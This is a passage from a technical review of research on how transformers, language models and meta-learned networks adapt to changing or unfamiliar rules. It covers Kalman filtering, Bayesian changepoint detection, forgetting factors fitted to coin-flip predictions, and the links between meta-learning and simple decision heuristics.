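### Tracking drift without a built-in λ

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained a transformer with ordinary attention on a more general kind of drift. At each step, the new coefficients are the old ones multiplied by a matrix F, plus noise. The optimal predictor for such a system is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the coefficients and a measure of its uncertainty, and corrects the estimate more strongly when it is less certain. In the example in the table above, a Kalman filter would have an error of at most about 0.53, so even the best single gated layer has noticeably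 more error than the optimum.

When the prompt included F and the noise levels, the transformer's predictions approached those of the Kalman filter as the context grew to 40 measurements. Leaving out the noise levels made little difference. When the prompt also left out F, the transformer came close to a Kalman filter that had all the missing information if there were two coefficients, but with eight it performed about as well as simple stochastic gradient descent, which has no model of the drift.

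A likely reason is that F has 64 entries when there are eight coefficients and only four when there are two. Forty measurements cannot determine 64 unknown numbers as well as the coefficients. A network can infer how its environment is changing from the context alone, but only if the change follows a rule that is simple enough for the amount of data.

The number of layers also matters. In a related test on a nonlinear system, Akram and Vikalo compared the transformer's predictions with those of an extended Kalman filter, which adapts the Kalman filter to nonlinear systems. The average squared difference was 1.03 with one layer and 0.05 with 16.

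### From fading to resetting

A model with a single λ cannot forget faster when the rule breaks. Many practical gated models compute a separate gate for each item, and Li and colleagues analyse this version. An example's weight is then the product of all later gates, so one gate near zero brings the weights of all earlier examples close to zero.

Suppose a prompt has 50 noiseless examples of an old rule followed by 50 of an unrelated new one, and each rule has ten coefficients. Always answering zero gives an error of 10. The formulas in *Gating is Weighting* give an error of 5.9 for ungated attention and 1.8 for attention with a gate that closes at the break.

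However, the gate has to close at the right moment. Li and colleagues put a marker between the tasks in each prompt, and networks trained without markers did worse. Their gates also have values between 0 and 1, so a gate with a single value can never give an old example more weight than a newer one, even when the older task is more relevant. A gate with a separate value for each dimension can avoid this limit.

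Without markers, a network has to infer the moment of the break from the data. Statisticians have an exact method for that problem. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last changepoint. Each new observation leads to three operations:

1. Multiply the weight of each run length by the probability that its data gave to the new observation.
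2. Move a fraction H of each weight to run length zero, in case a change has just occurred, and let the rest grow by one step. H is the hazard, the chance that a run of that age ends now.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and predict the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths.

LIN, the algorithm from the coin experiments, averages over segmentations in the same way. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Fearnhead and Liu derived the run-length calculation independently. Adams and MacKay tried the calculation on measurements taken while drilling a well. The estimated run length dropped to zero at the sudden shifts between layers of rock, and the predictions became less certain just afterwards, as they should when few relevant data remain.

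The user must specify the hazard and the kind of data within each run, and the method assumes that data from before a break don't help predict data after it. It also slows as data accumulate, because every observation adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the run lengths whose combined probability is negligible.

### How a transformer can average over changepoints

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, by Dudley, Bi and colleagues, proves that a transformer can carry out a similar calculation for linear regression with one break. The proof describes a four-layer network that works as follows.

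At each position, the first layer computes running sums of x², xy and y². With several inputs, the first sum is a table of products. Attention produces averages, so the network multiplies each average by the position number to get the sum.

For each candidate break k, the second layer fetches the sums at position k and subtracts them from the latest sums, leaving the sums for only the examples after k.

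The last two layers compute the posterior probability of each candidate. They also compute m_k, the best prediction for the new input if the break came after example k.

**Averaging.** The final prediction is ŷ = Σ α_k m_k, where α_k is the probability of candidate k.

A small case with one input shows why sums are enough. The first two examples follow y = 2x and the next two follow y = −x.

| Example | x | y | Sum of x² | Sum of xy | Sum of y² |
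|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

If the break came after example 2, the later examples have a sum of xy equal to 5 − 10 = −5 and a sum of x² equal to 10 − 5 = 5. The slope that fits them best is −5/5 = −1, which is correct. Using all four examples would give 5/10 = 0.5, which fits neither rule. The sum of y² makes it possible to calculate how badly each candidate fits:

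| Candidate break | Slope after it | Squared error before it | Squared error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 20 |
| After example 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After example 3 | −1 | 7.5 | 0 |

The last two rows also reveal a slip in the published proof. Its formula for the probability of a candidate uses only the examples after the break, on the incorrect assumption that the terms for earlier examples cancel out. These terms don't cancel because each candidate has a different set of earlier examples. Here, the fit after the break is perfect for two candidates, and only the examples before it show that example 3 belongs to the new rule. The construction can still work, since the sums that the network fetches at position k already describe the earlier examples.

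The number of attention heads depends on how many positions the break could occur at. A head is a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the context, and in this construction each head fetches the sums from one candidate position. If the break could fall anywhere from example 10 to example 20, there are 11 candidates, and the second layer uses 11 heads plus one for the latest sums. If the exact position is known, one head is enough, and the network has no probabilities to compute. If nothing is known about the timing, every earlier position is a candidate, and the number of heads grows with the length of the context. Adams and MacKay's method also slows down as the number of candidates grows, but a transformer cannot add heads as it processes the context. The proof shows that this many heads are sufficient, but another design might need fewer.

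The proof also shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The result for drift is stronger in that respect, since Qin and colleagues prove that their idealised training converges, though for a much simpler network. For breaks, the evidence about training comes from experiments.

### What trained transformers did at a break

Dudley and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on sequences of 30 examples. In each sequence, one linear rule generated the examples before a break and an unrelated one generated the rest. In training, the break came after a random example between the 10th and the 20th. In the test, it always came after the 12th, and the team averaged the errors over 5,000 sequences.

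The experiment compared four versions of the network, which differed in the information attached to each position about when the break would occur. The first received no such information, the second received only the range of possible break positions (10 to 20), the third received the exact position from the start, and the fourth received the exact position only after the break. The first two behaved almost identically, because a network trained only on breaks between 10 and 20 can learn that range for itself.

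Before the break, the network with advance notice had the lowest error because it could rely fully on the old rule, while the others had to hedge. A Bayesian predictor shows how much hedging is appropriate. After 12 examples that clearly fit the old rule, nine possible positions for the break remain, from 12 to 20, so there is a one-in-nine chance that the next example follows the new rule. The best guess for an unknown rule is zero, so the predictor shrinks its old-rule prediction by a ninth. This makes the prediction slightly less accurate if the old rule still holds and limits the error if it does not.

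All four versions made large errors on the first example after the break. The network with advance notice had been told that the old rule had ended but had no data on the new one, so it could do no better than at the start of the sequence. The other three still relied mainly on the old rule and did much worse. One step later, the network that had just been notified of the break caught up with the one given advance notice. The other two needed several more examples to catch up.

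The most important result is that the networks closely matched ideal predictors: Bayesian averaging over the 11 possible breaks for the network with information about the range, and a regression on data from the current rule alone for the network with advance notice. Training seems able to find a solution as good as the one in the proof, although matching predictions do not establish that the network uses the same running sums internally.

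In another variant, the new coefficients were the old ones with their signs reversed, plus a little noise. The best approach is then to use the old data to estimate the old rule, and reverse that estimate to get a first guess at the new one. The transformer with advance notice did about as well as a statistical method designed to do this. No forgetting factor could do the same, because a λ between 0 and 1 can shrink the influence of an old example but cannot reverse it. Adams and MacKay's method would not help either, since it assumes that the old and new rules are unrelated. So the network had learned something about how the rule changes that a simple preference for recent data would not capture. That knowledge would presumably mislead it if the next break led to an unrelated rule.

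Dudley and colleagues repeated the experiment with dynamical systems, where each state is a linear function of the previous state plus noise. The network received 40 states, with breaks between steps 15 and 25 in training and at step 17 in the test. This problem is harder because successive observations depend on each other and the network has to identify a whole matrix from a few transitions after the break. As before, without information about the timing, the transformer closely followed Bayesian averaging, and with full information it matched a regression that was given the break's location.

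In both experiments the test break lay inside the training range. Placing it at 12 instead of the midpoint, 15, rules out the possibility that the network had only learned to predict a change halfway through, but it does not test a break at a time that never occurred in training. The match to Bayesian averaging suggests that the network would recover slowly from a break after example 5 or from a second, later break, because a Bayesian predictor limited to a single break between 10 and 20 gives both no probability. The transformer trained without changes recovered slowly in this way on pairs of symbols. The proof also covers only one break.

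### Telling a model about a coming change

In practice, the date of a change is often public. Governments announce new health policies, and central banks publish the dates of their meetings. Dudley and colleagues tested whether versions of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables of data, could use such dates in forecasting without retraining.

The first test used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Each episode covered 30 time steps around a change in policy. To forecast the next three values of one episode, the model received the other episodes in full, including those for other diseases. Every version of the input included whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases. Some also included each row's distance in time from the policy change.

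Adding the timing reduced the average error by roughly 25%, but only for forecasts made shortly before the change. Those forecasts extend past the change, and a model without the date continues the old trend. The advantage faded after the change, once the model had new data to use. The gain is therefore evidence that advance notice helps, but it is little evidence of whether the model can detect a change unaided. It also depends on someone knowing the date and the likely direction of the effect, which is possible for a planned policy but not for a new strain of virus.

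The second test used announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. The model forecast the next day's value of the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, and of the S&P 500 share index. Its inputs included the values for the previous ten days and recent averages. For both series, the error was lowest when the input also gave the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. A wave-like encoding of the same number gave the second-lowest error, and the version without dates had the highest.

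The team did not include, as a baseline, the forecast that tomorrow's value will equal today's. This rule is very hard to beat for an interest rate that barely moves between meetings, and Gigerenzer would ask for this comparison first.

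## Language models shown a coin that changes

The networks in the coin and regression experiments trained on the same kind of changing sequences they were tested on. A large language model instead learns from ordinary text, which contains few long lists of coin flips. If it can still track a coin whose probability of heads changes, then general text may supply the variety that step 1 of the reply to Gigerenzer requires.

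Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested this on small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. They wrote the flips as a sentence (the coin landed on heads, then on tails, and so on), recorded the probabilities the model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

Averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt, every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to correct this. Models without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Tuned models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always land on the same side. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the bias. Three flips brought their predictions noticeably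 closer to the true bias, although a gap remained even after 100.

### The fitted forgetting factors

Gupta and colleagues simulated a changing coin with 50 flips at 75% heads, then 50 at 25%. They compared each model's predictions with those of a simple update rule that keeps two counts, α for heads and β for tails. After each flip, the rule multiplies both counts by the forgetting factor λ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is α/(α + β).

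Suppose both counts start at 1 and the coin lands heads, heads, tails. With λ = 1, the counts end at 3 for heads and 2 for tails, so the estimated probability of heads is 60%. This is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes. With λ = 0.5, the counts end at 0.875 and 1.125, so the estimate is 44%.

The researchers then searched for the λ that made the rule match each model most closely. The table shows each of these values as an effective window, 1/(1 − λ).

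| Model | λ without instruction tuning | Window (flips) | λ with instruction tuning | Window (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

All the models discounted old flips, but at very different rates. For this sequence, the constant λ with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.89. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-2 and the tuned Mistral were close to that, and the other five discounted old flips much too fast. With λ = 0.31, the latest flip makes up 69% of the estimate, so the estimated probability of heads is at least 69% after any head and at most 31% after any tail, regardless of the earlier flips.

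Gupta and colleagues write that instruction tuning generally shortens the window, and suggest that tuned models switch more readily when new examples arrive. But only three families in the table have both a base and a tuned version, and in one of them, Mistral, the window lengthens from about three flips to eleven. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted the same three families on two other tasks, a die whose favoured face changes after 50 rolls and a bell curve whose mean drops from 2 to −2. Every fitted discount factor was again below 1. They report stronger discounting after instruction tuning and mention no exception for Mistral, so Mistral's coin result may depend on the task or the prompt.

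Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors, such as the preference for heads. At least under their own rule, this explanation can only hold early in a sequence. With Llama's λ of 0.88, the starting counts supply about 2% of the estimate after 20 flips.

They also tested whether the forgetting came from attention, the mechanism that controls how much a transformer draws on each earlier item. They placed a block of flips from one coin in the middle of flips from another and measured the total attention on each coin's flips. This attention had almost no correlation with how extreme the model's estimate was relative to the Bayesian answer (0.02 and −0.03). But that Bayesian answer assumes λ = 1, which their own fits had ruled out, so the result is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' introduction describes attention as unrelated to the quality of the updates,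 but their results include a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and the distance from the best-fitting rule. That correlation could arise simply because both quantities change as the list grows longer.

### Coins that stay the same

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, one coin flip per turn of a conversation for 100 turns. Each coin had a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% probability of heads, so the test measures how well models accumulate evidence but not whether they detect change.

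The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly, but were often overconfident, moving towards 0% or 100% when the Bayesian answer was much more moderate.

The larger models seem to exaggerate the coin's bias, which a fitted λ cannot represent. A short memory does not explain this overconfidence. It makes single predictions extreme, but over many runs a recency-weighted average of flips from a 75% coin still averages 75%. The BayesBench curves are averages over runs, and some of them overshot the true bias. If a model exaggerates the bias, this would increase its loss just after the coin changes. For example, if the coin has just switched to 25% heads and a model still predicts heads with 95% probability, its expected loss is 3.3 bits per flip, compared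 with 1.6 bits for a model that predicts heads with 75% probability.

Falck and colleagues have a more basic objection to calling this behaviour Bayesian. They illustrate it with a drug trial of 100 patients. To decide whether to continue the trial after the first 50, the company asks a language model to generate the remaining outcomes. The trial's design guarantees that the order of the patients carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. A Bayesian predictor that assumes exchangeability must ignore the order. If the model's average prediction for patient 51 depends on whether it generates that patient's outcome first or last, its predictions are incoherent.

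Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty shrank more slowly with more flips in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 than in a Bayesian predictor. Forgetting could produce this pattern, because a predictor with a fixed window stops becoming more certain once the window is full.

Gupta and colleagues set exchangeability aside to study the update alone. A stronger reply is that order is informative whenever the coin might change, as it is for PTW. This reply works for a bare list of flips, since nothing in the list rules out a change. But if the drug trial prompt makes clear that the patients come in no particular order, giving recent patients more weight would be a mistake.

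Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are sensitive to arbitrary order and ask how much this increases their loss. They prove that the expected extra loss from using one arbitrary order is the sum of the loss of a predictor that averages over all the orders and a penalty that is never negative. Order sensitivity therefore cannot reduce expected loss on exchangeable data, though it may increase it only slightly. After 256 flips of a steady coin, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.020 bits per flip relative to the Bayesian predictor, and the 14B version lost 0.011. The researchers mixed in 1% of an even guess to rule out extreme predictions. They exclude tasks in which position matters, as it would with a changing coin.

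If forgetting caused all of the extra loss, the forgetting factor λ would be roughly 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger, equivalent to windows of about 16 and 27 flips. Both windows are longer than any in the table above. Perhaps the Qwen models have longer memories than the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Or language models may remember more flips when the coin looks steady, which would be a sign of real inference.

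### Habit or inference

One fitted λ cannot show why a network favours recent tokens (the words or parts of words that it reads). A network that always favours them would have a λ below 1 on any list of flips, but a network that had inferred that this particular coin was volatile could have the same λ. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the sequences all changed once, at the same point and by the same amount, and they contained no evidence of change until flip 51.

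Some evidence from other tasks suggests that language models favor recent information. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that as the input approaches the maximum length, models increasingly do better when the relevant information is near the end. Language models that choose actions for reward also rely heavily on recent outcomes, and *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that they lack the human tendency to switch actions after a surprise.

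A better test would fit λ for the same model on coins that change at different rates. If the model has a fixed habit, λ should stay the same. If it infers the rate of change, λ should approach 1 on a steady coin and fall as changes become more common. For a coin that switches at random between 75% and 25% heads, the best constant λ is about 0.97 when it switches once every 1,000 flips on average, 0.91 at once every 100, and 0.88 at once every 50. Much faster coins would be less useful because the best λ rises again, to about 0.9 with a switch every ten flips, as single flips are too noisy to reveal such brief changes. The sequences would also need several switches before the fit begins, so that the model could learn the rate.

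Some recent studies come close to this test, although they did not fit λ at several rates. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the rate of change. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state jumps at random between a few values, and each value has its own probabilities for the symbol the observer sees. The simplest case is a coin that switches at random between two biases. The researchers used 234 settings, with rates of change equivalent to such a coin switching every 4, 8, 40 or 200 flips on average.

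In many of the settings, Qwen and Llama models approached the accuracy of an algorithm that was given all the true probabilities, despite having no training on these sequences. When the state changed slowly, they needed a longer context and ended further from the optimum. A fixed recency-weighted average could not do well across such varied settings. But success under fast change requires little memory, because the latest symbol alone is almost enough for the best prediction. A model limited to a short window of recent symbols would also do worse under slow change.

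The team also tested a language model on records of animal behaviour. Given more than 1,000 past trials, it predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. The language model did much worse with rats whose chances of reward drifted over time. Longer histories barely improved those predictions, and a specialised model was still far more accurate.

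In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3 1.7B. They replaced part of its activity on one sequence with values derived from another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. When the state changed quickly and the symbols had little noise, they could steer the prediction with statistics based on the latest symbol alone. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, those statistics had almost no effect, but they could steer the prediction with a weighted combination of the last four symbols.

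The model's calculation therefore depended on the data and was not fixed. But the two settings differed in noise as well as in the rate of change, and either difference could have caused the shift. Dai and colleagues also conclude that language models rely on a finite window even when a longer memory would give better predictions.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) put repeated changes in a single long context. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of 1,000 random numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. After 100 of the new numbers, a Bayesian predictor that assumes a steady source would expect a mean of only about 336. The model's predictions moved to the new mean much faster. They also spread out after the change, as they should when the source is uncertain, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

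Sarfati and colleagues then used ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, alternating between the two means from block to block. The model adapted faster at later switches than at early ones. With a constant λ, it would have adapted at the same speed each time, so it must have used something in the context besides recency. Because the same two means kept returning, however, the model may have recognised a distribution it had already seen without inferring anything about how often changes occur. A sequence with a new mean in every block would rule out that explanation.

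## Simple heuristics found by a learner with limited resources

Researchers designed most of the simple rules that Gigerenzer recommends, whereas a network learns its procedure through training. This contrast would be weaker if training could also produce the simple rules. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* by training a network to choose between two options using several cues, with a penalty on the network's complexity. Each cue's importance stays the same throughout a task, so the experiment concerns ignoring cues rather than forgetting old observations.

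### Two heuristics that can disagree

Binz and colleagues give the example of choosing a film. Film A has the higher average rating, while film B has won an Oscar and has a director the viewer knows. The viewer knows from past experience that the rating is the best guide.

Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue has pointed to the better option when it favoured one of them. It decides by the first cue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest. Here that cue is the rating, so it chooses A. Equal weighting, or tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses B by two to one.

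The right heuristic depends on how much each cue matters. Suppose the rating is worth 6 points, the director 3 and the Oscar 2. Film A, which is ahead only on rating, beats film B by 6 to 5, so take-the-best is right. If the rating is worth only 4 points, film B wins by 5 to 4 and take-the-best is wrong. With yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always picks the same option as adding up all the points if no combination of less important cues can outweigh a more important one.

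### A penalty on complexity

The network is recurrent, like the LSTMs in the coin experiments. Each task consists of ten comparisons between two options, each described by four numerical cues. The network sees one comparison at a time, chooses an option and then receives the correct answer. It uses this feedback to estimate a weight for each cue, and its next choice depends on the weighted sum of the differences between the two options' cue values. The true weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a high value on a cue can count for or against an option.

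Training minimises

E[Σ −log p(correct option | cues, earlier comparisons; θ)] + β × KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)).

The first term is the usual log loss, averaged over tasks, and the second is the penalty. Training learns a distribution q over the network's weights θ instead of a single value for each, and q also shows how precise each weight needs to be. The prior p favours weights of zero. The KL divergence between q and p measures how much information it takes to store the network. A weight adds little to this amount if it could take almost any value without affecting the choices, and more if it has to be exact. The number β sets how heavily this information is penalised, and β = 0 gives ordinary meta-learning.

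The penalty therefore applies to the whole procedure for turning feedback into cue weights. Using a cue carries no direct penalty, so a preference for fewer cues is not simply built in.

### Which environments produce which heuristic

Binz and colleagues trained separate networks for three environments. In the first, the cues arrived in order of importance, but the network had to learn whether high values were good or bad. In the second, high values always counted in an option's favour, but the order of importance was unknown. The third gave neither kind of information.

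They summarised the estimated cue weights with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all cues have equal weight. With four cues, it reaches its maximum of 0.75 when a single cue has all the weight.

With β = 0.01, the network given the ranking had coefficients close to the maximum, so it relied on one cue. The network given the directions had coefficients close to zero, which amounts to equal weighting. The network given neither had coefficients across the whole range and weighted the cues individually.

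A likely reason is that each kind of information makes a shortcut possible. If the directions are known, adding up the cues is a reasonable strategy even before any feedback. If the ranking is known, the network needs to learn only the direction of the top cue. In the third environment, it has to learn from feedback which cues matter and in which direction, so it can leave out less.

Networks trained without the penalty (β = 0) leaned towards the same heuristics in the first few comparisons but later gave each cue its own weight. Training in the right environment was therefore not enough on its own to produce lasting heuristics.

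This result justifies heuristics because they use fewer resources. If training succeeds, the network with β = 0 has the lowest prediction loss in its own environment, and a penalty can only make the network simpler by giving up some of that performance. Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that ignoring information can improve predictions, mainly when data are scarce or the world is uncertain. The network faced much less uncertainty than in those cases, because it had trained on 32 million tasks from the same distribution as the test.

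### Tests on people

Critics of heuristics research had complained that a toolbox of heuristics can explain any behaviour unless the theory specifies when people will use each one. The network predicts when people will use each heuristic. Binz and colleagues tested these predictions on students at the University of Marburg, who predicted the winners of sports contests between aliens. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten comparisons, with feedback after every choice. The experimenters announced each new task, so the students did not have to detect changes themselves.

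| What participants knew | Number of cues | Participants | Strategy the theory predicted | Participants it explained best | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | Single cue | 23 (82%) | 68% |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | Equal weighting | 24 (100%) | 74% |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | Individual weights (penalised network) | 22 (81%) | 72% |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | Individual weights (penalised network) | 9 (39%) | 57% |

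The researchers first tested the version without any information with four cues, but it proved too difficult. Only 14 of the 23 participants did better than chance, and equal weighting best explained six. The researchers then reduced the number of cues to two, so the support for individual weights comes mainly from an easier task than those in the other two conditions.

The comparison also favoured the heuristics in one respect. Binz and colleagues did not give the ranking or the directions to the main alternative, an ideal observer that weighs all the cues by approximate Bayesian inference. Participants had this information, and so, in effect, did the heuristics that matched them. An ideal observer with the same information would have been a stronger competitor.

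The single-cue rule is also simpler than take-the-best. The cues were continuous numbers, so the top cue almost always distinguished the options and further search was rarely needed. The experiment supports decisions based on one reason, but it does not test take-the-best's step-by-step search through the cues.

Response times give some independent support for the penalty. Binz and colleagues fitted β to each person's choices. People with a higher β, whose choices matched a simpler network, tended to decide faster. The rank correlation between β and response time was −0.42 in the ranking experiment and −0.36 in the directions experiment.

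Participants did better with directions than with a ranking. The researchers suggest that positive relationships may be more common in everyday life, but directions are also more useful in this task. With four uncorrelated cues and no noise, adding up the cues gives the right answer about 83% of the time when their directions are known. The most important cue alone gives it about 79% of the time, and only after the participant has learned its direction.

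### Heuristics as extreme priors

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) derives both heuristics mathematically without a penalty on complexity. The first model is a regression that is given the direction of each cue. Its prior for each cue weight is half of a bell curve with width η, so small weights are more likely than large ones and weights with the wrong sign are impossible.

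When η is very large, the prior has almost no influence and the model behaves like ordinary regression. As η approaches zero, the prior dominates the data, and the estimated weights all shrink towards zero and become equal, at about 0.8η each. In the film example, A then scores about 0.8η and B about 1.6η, so the model chooses B, as equal weighting does, however strongly past data favour the rating.

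Take-the-best requires a second model, whose prior suppresses only the information about how cues vary together. As this prior becomes stronger, the weight of each cue comes to depend only on its own validity. The researchers also have to add a decision rule that follows the cue with the strongest output, so the heuristic does not emerge from the prior alone.

Parpart and colleagues tested the first model on 20 data sets, on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep, that earlier researchers had used to show the strengths of heuristics. An intermediate prior predicted best on all 20, for every size of training sample. Even ordinary regression did better than equal weighting when both were given the directions. Regression usually does worse than heuristics on these data, apparently in large part because it gets some directions wrong. Parpart and colleagues conclude that it is better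 to give information less weight than to ignore it.

However, the simulations show which prior strength works best on the test comparisons, and a learner with ten examples would have to choose a strength without knowing this. Meta-learning could help, because a network trained on many similar tasks can learn how much to trust a small sample. The training and test comparisons also came from the same data set, so the results do not show which prior would work best after the environment changes.

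### Training on more realistic tasks

Binz and colleagues generated their training tasks from a formula. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) wanted more realistic tasks, so they asked Anthropic's language model Claude 2 to invent classification problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein, and then to supply the numbers. They trained a transformer on these problems and call the method ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

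The generated problems resembled 28 real data sets in several respects. A simple classifier levelled off at about 75% accuracy on both, compared with almost 100% on tasks generated from a formula. In both, some cues were correlated, and a few cues often provided most of the predictive information.

The transformer predicted people's choices better than seven other models in two experiments. In a classic test with six types of category, its errors were closer to people's (a mean squared difference of 0.03) than those of a network trained on formula-generated tasks (0.26). However, it learned much faster than people did.

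*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to predicting numbers and choosing between options. About 75% of the generated number problems followed a straight line, usually a rising one. The trained transformer learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do.

For choices between options, the researchers asked Claude for three sets of about 7,000 problems: one with cues in order of importance, one with cues that all pointed in a positive direction, and one with neither requirement. They then tested the trained models on the alien-contest tasks and reported that the models used the same heuristics as people. The average Gini coefficient was 0.34 when the ranking was known, 0.07 when the directions were known, and 0.18 when neither was known.

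The second figure fits equal weighting well, but the first is weak evidence for decisions based on one reason. Four cues with weights in the ratio 6:3:2:1 have a coefficient of 0.33, yet the three smaller weights make up half the total. The true weights in the test tasks have an average coefficient of about 0.3, so a model that weighted every cue correctly would have a similar coefficient. This model had no penalty on complexity, and the unpenalised network in the earlier study also ended up using several cues.

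The 2025 model also explained people's choices in the two experiments that gave no information about ranking or direction. It was the best model for an estimated 73% of participants with two cues and 63% with four. The comparison included the two heuristics and an unpenalised network, but not the penalised network, which had explained the choices of most participants in the original two-cue experiment. It is therefore unclear whether realistic tasks can replace limited resources as an explanation.

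*Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2025) limited the capacity of a model trained on tasks from a language model. The limited model explained people's choices in two category-learning experiments better than eight other models, and was much better than its competitors at matching how quickly people learn. Limited capacity therefore seems to matter even when the training tasks are realistic.

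### Objections to learned heuristics

Gigerenzer and the psychologist Peter Todd object to explaining simple decisions as the best use of limited resources. They argue that calculating when to stop looking for information can be as hard as solving the original problem, so a mind that did this would save nothing. Binz and colleagues reply that the optimisation happens during meta-learning, perhaps during evolution, so a person facing a new task only runs the finished procedure. This answers the objection about individual decisions but does not explain how people acquired the procedure. Participants did not improve from one task to the next, which suggests that they had it before the experiment began.

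Another objection, from Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell, is that such theories leave the hardest part unexplained, because researchers decide in advance how the learner should represent the environment. Binz and colleagues accept that their own task distribution may be hard to justify, but reply that meta-learning needs only examples of tasks, which could come from the real world. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a 2023 article by Binz, Dasgupta and others, similarly argues that a model can learn which numerical relationships are likely by training on many realistic problems, so researchers do not have to specify them.

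The work with Claude goes some way towards this, but researchers made important choices. Their prompts fixed the number of cues and required the answer to be predictable from them. For two of the three sets of choice problems, the prompts also specified the property meant to lead to a heuristic. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their method still depends on scientific judgement about which features of the environment matter.

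### Where the comparison with heuristics fails

Heuristics and trained networks both use structure from past experience. Take-the-best needs a ranking of cues, equal weighting needs their directions, and a network's weights reflect the tasks it trained on. Heuristics and networks differ greatly in how much computation they need and how easily people can check them.

Anyone can see why take-the-best chose film A and can object if the rating is out of date. Binz and colleagues had to train their network and then analyse the cue weights it produced to find out what it was doing. They acknowledge that their method cannot directly predict which properties of an environment will lead to which strategy.

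The network has about 52,000 weights before the penalty removes any, and the transformer for number problems has roughly 300,000, while the single-cue rule has one adjustable number. The penalty also accounts only for storage, not for training or gathering information, which heuristics are also meant to reduce. Take-the-best can stop after one cue, but the network receives all four every time, even if it uses only one.

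In exchange, the network can revise its cue weights during a task as feedback arrives, while take-the-best with a fixed ranking keeps using the same cue after it stops being useful. But Binz and colleagues trained their networks only on tasks whose cue weights never changed, and in the 2025 work on number problems the researchers shuffled the examples within each task, which would have removed any trend over time. Like the transformer trained on unchanging pairs of symbols, these networks would probably be slow to adjust if a cue lost its value halfway through a task.

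## Regression tasks left out of training

Most of the regression networks above were trained on an unlimited supply of rules and tested on rules from the same distribution. Step 4 of the reply to Gigerenzer concerns rules left out of training. Regression suits this test because researchers can choose which rules to withhold and can calculate the best performance any method could achieve. In the experiments below, each sequence follows one rule throughout, so the network has to learn an unfamiliar rule but does not have to notice a change.

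### Memorised rules and new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of training tasks to M. Each task was a rule with eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of these rules with fresh inputs and noise. They tested the transformer on new rules from the same distribution, with up to 16 examples per sequence.

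Two predictors serve as benchmarks. Both predict y = ⟨ŵ, x⟩ and differ only in how they estimate the coefficients ŵ. The memorising predictor takes a weighted average of the M training rules:

ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²),

where E_i is the total squared error of rule i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression:

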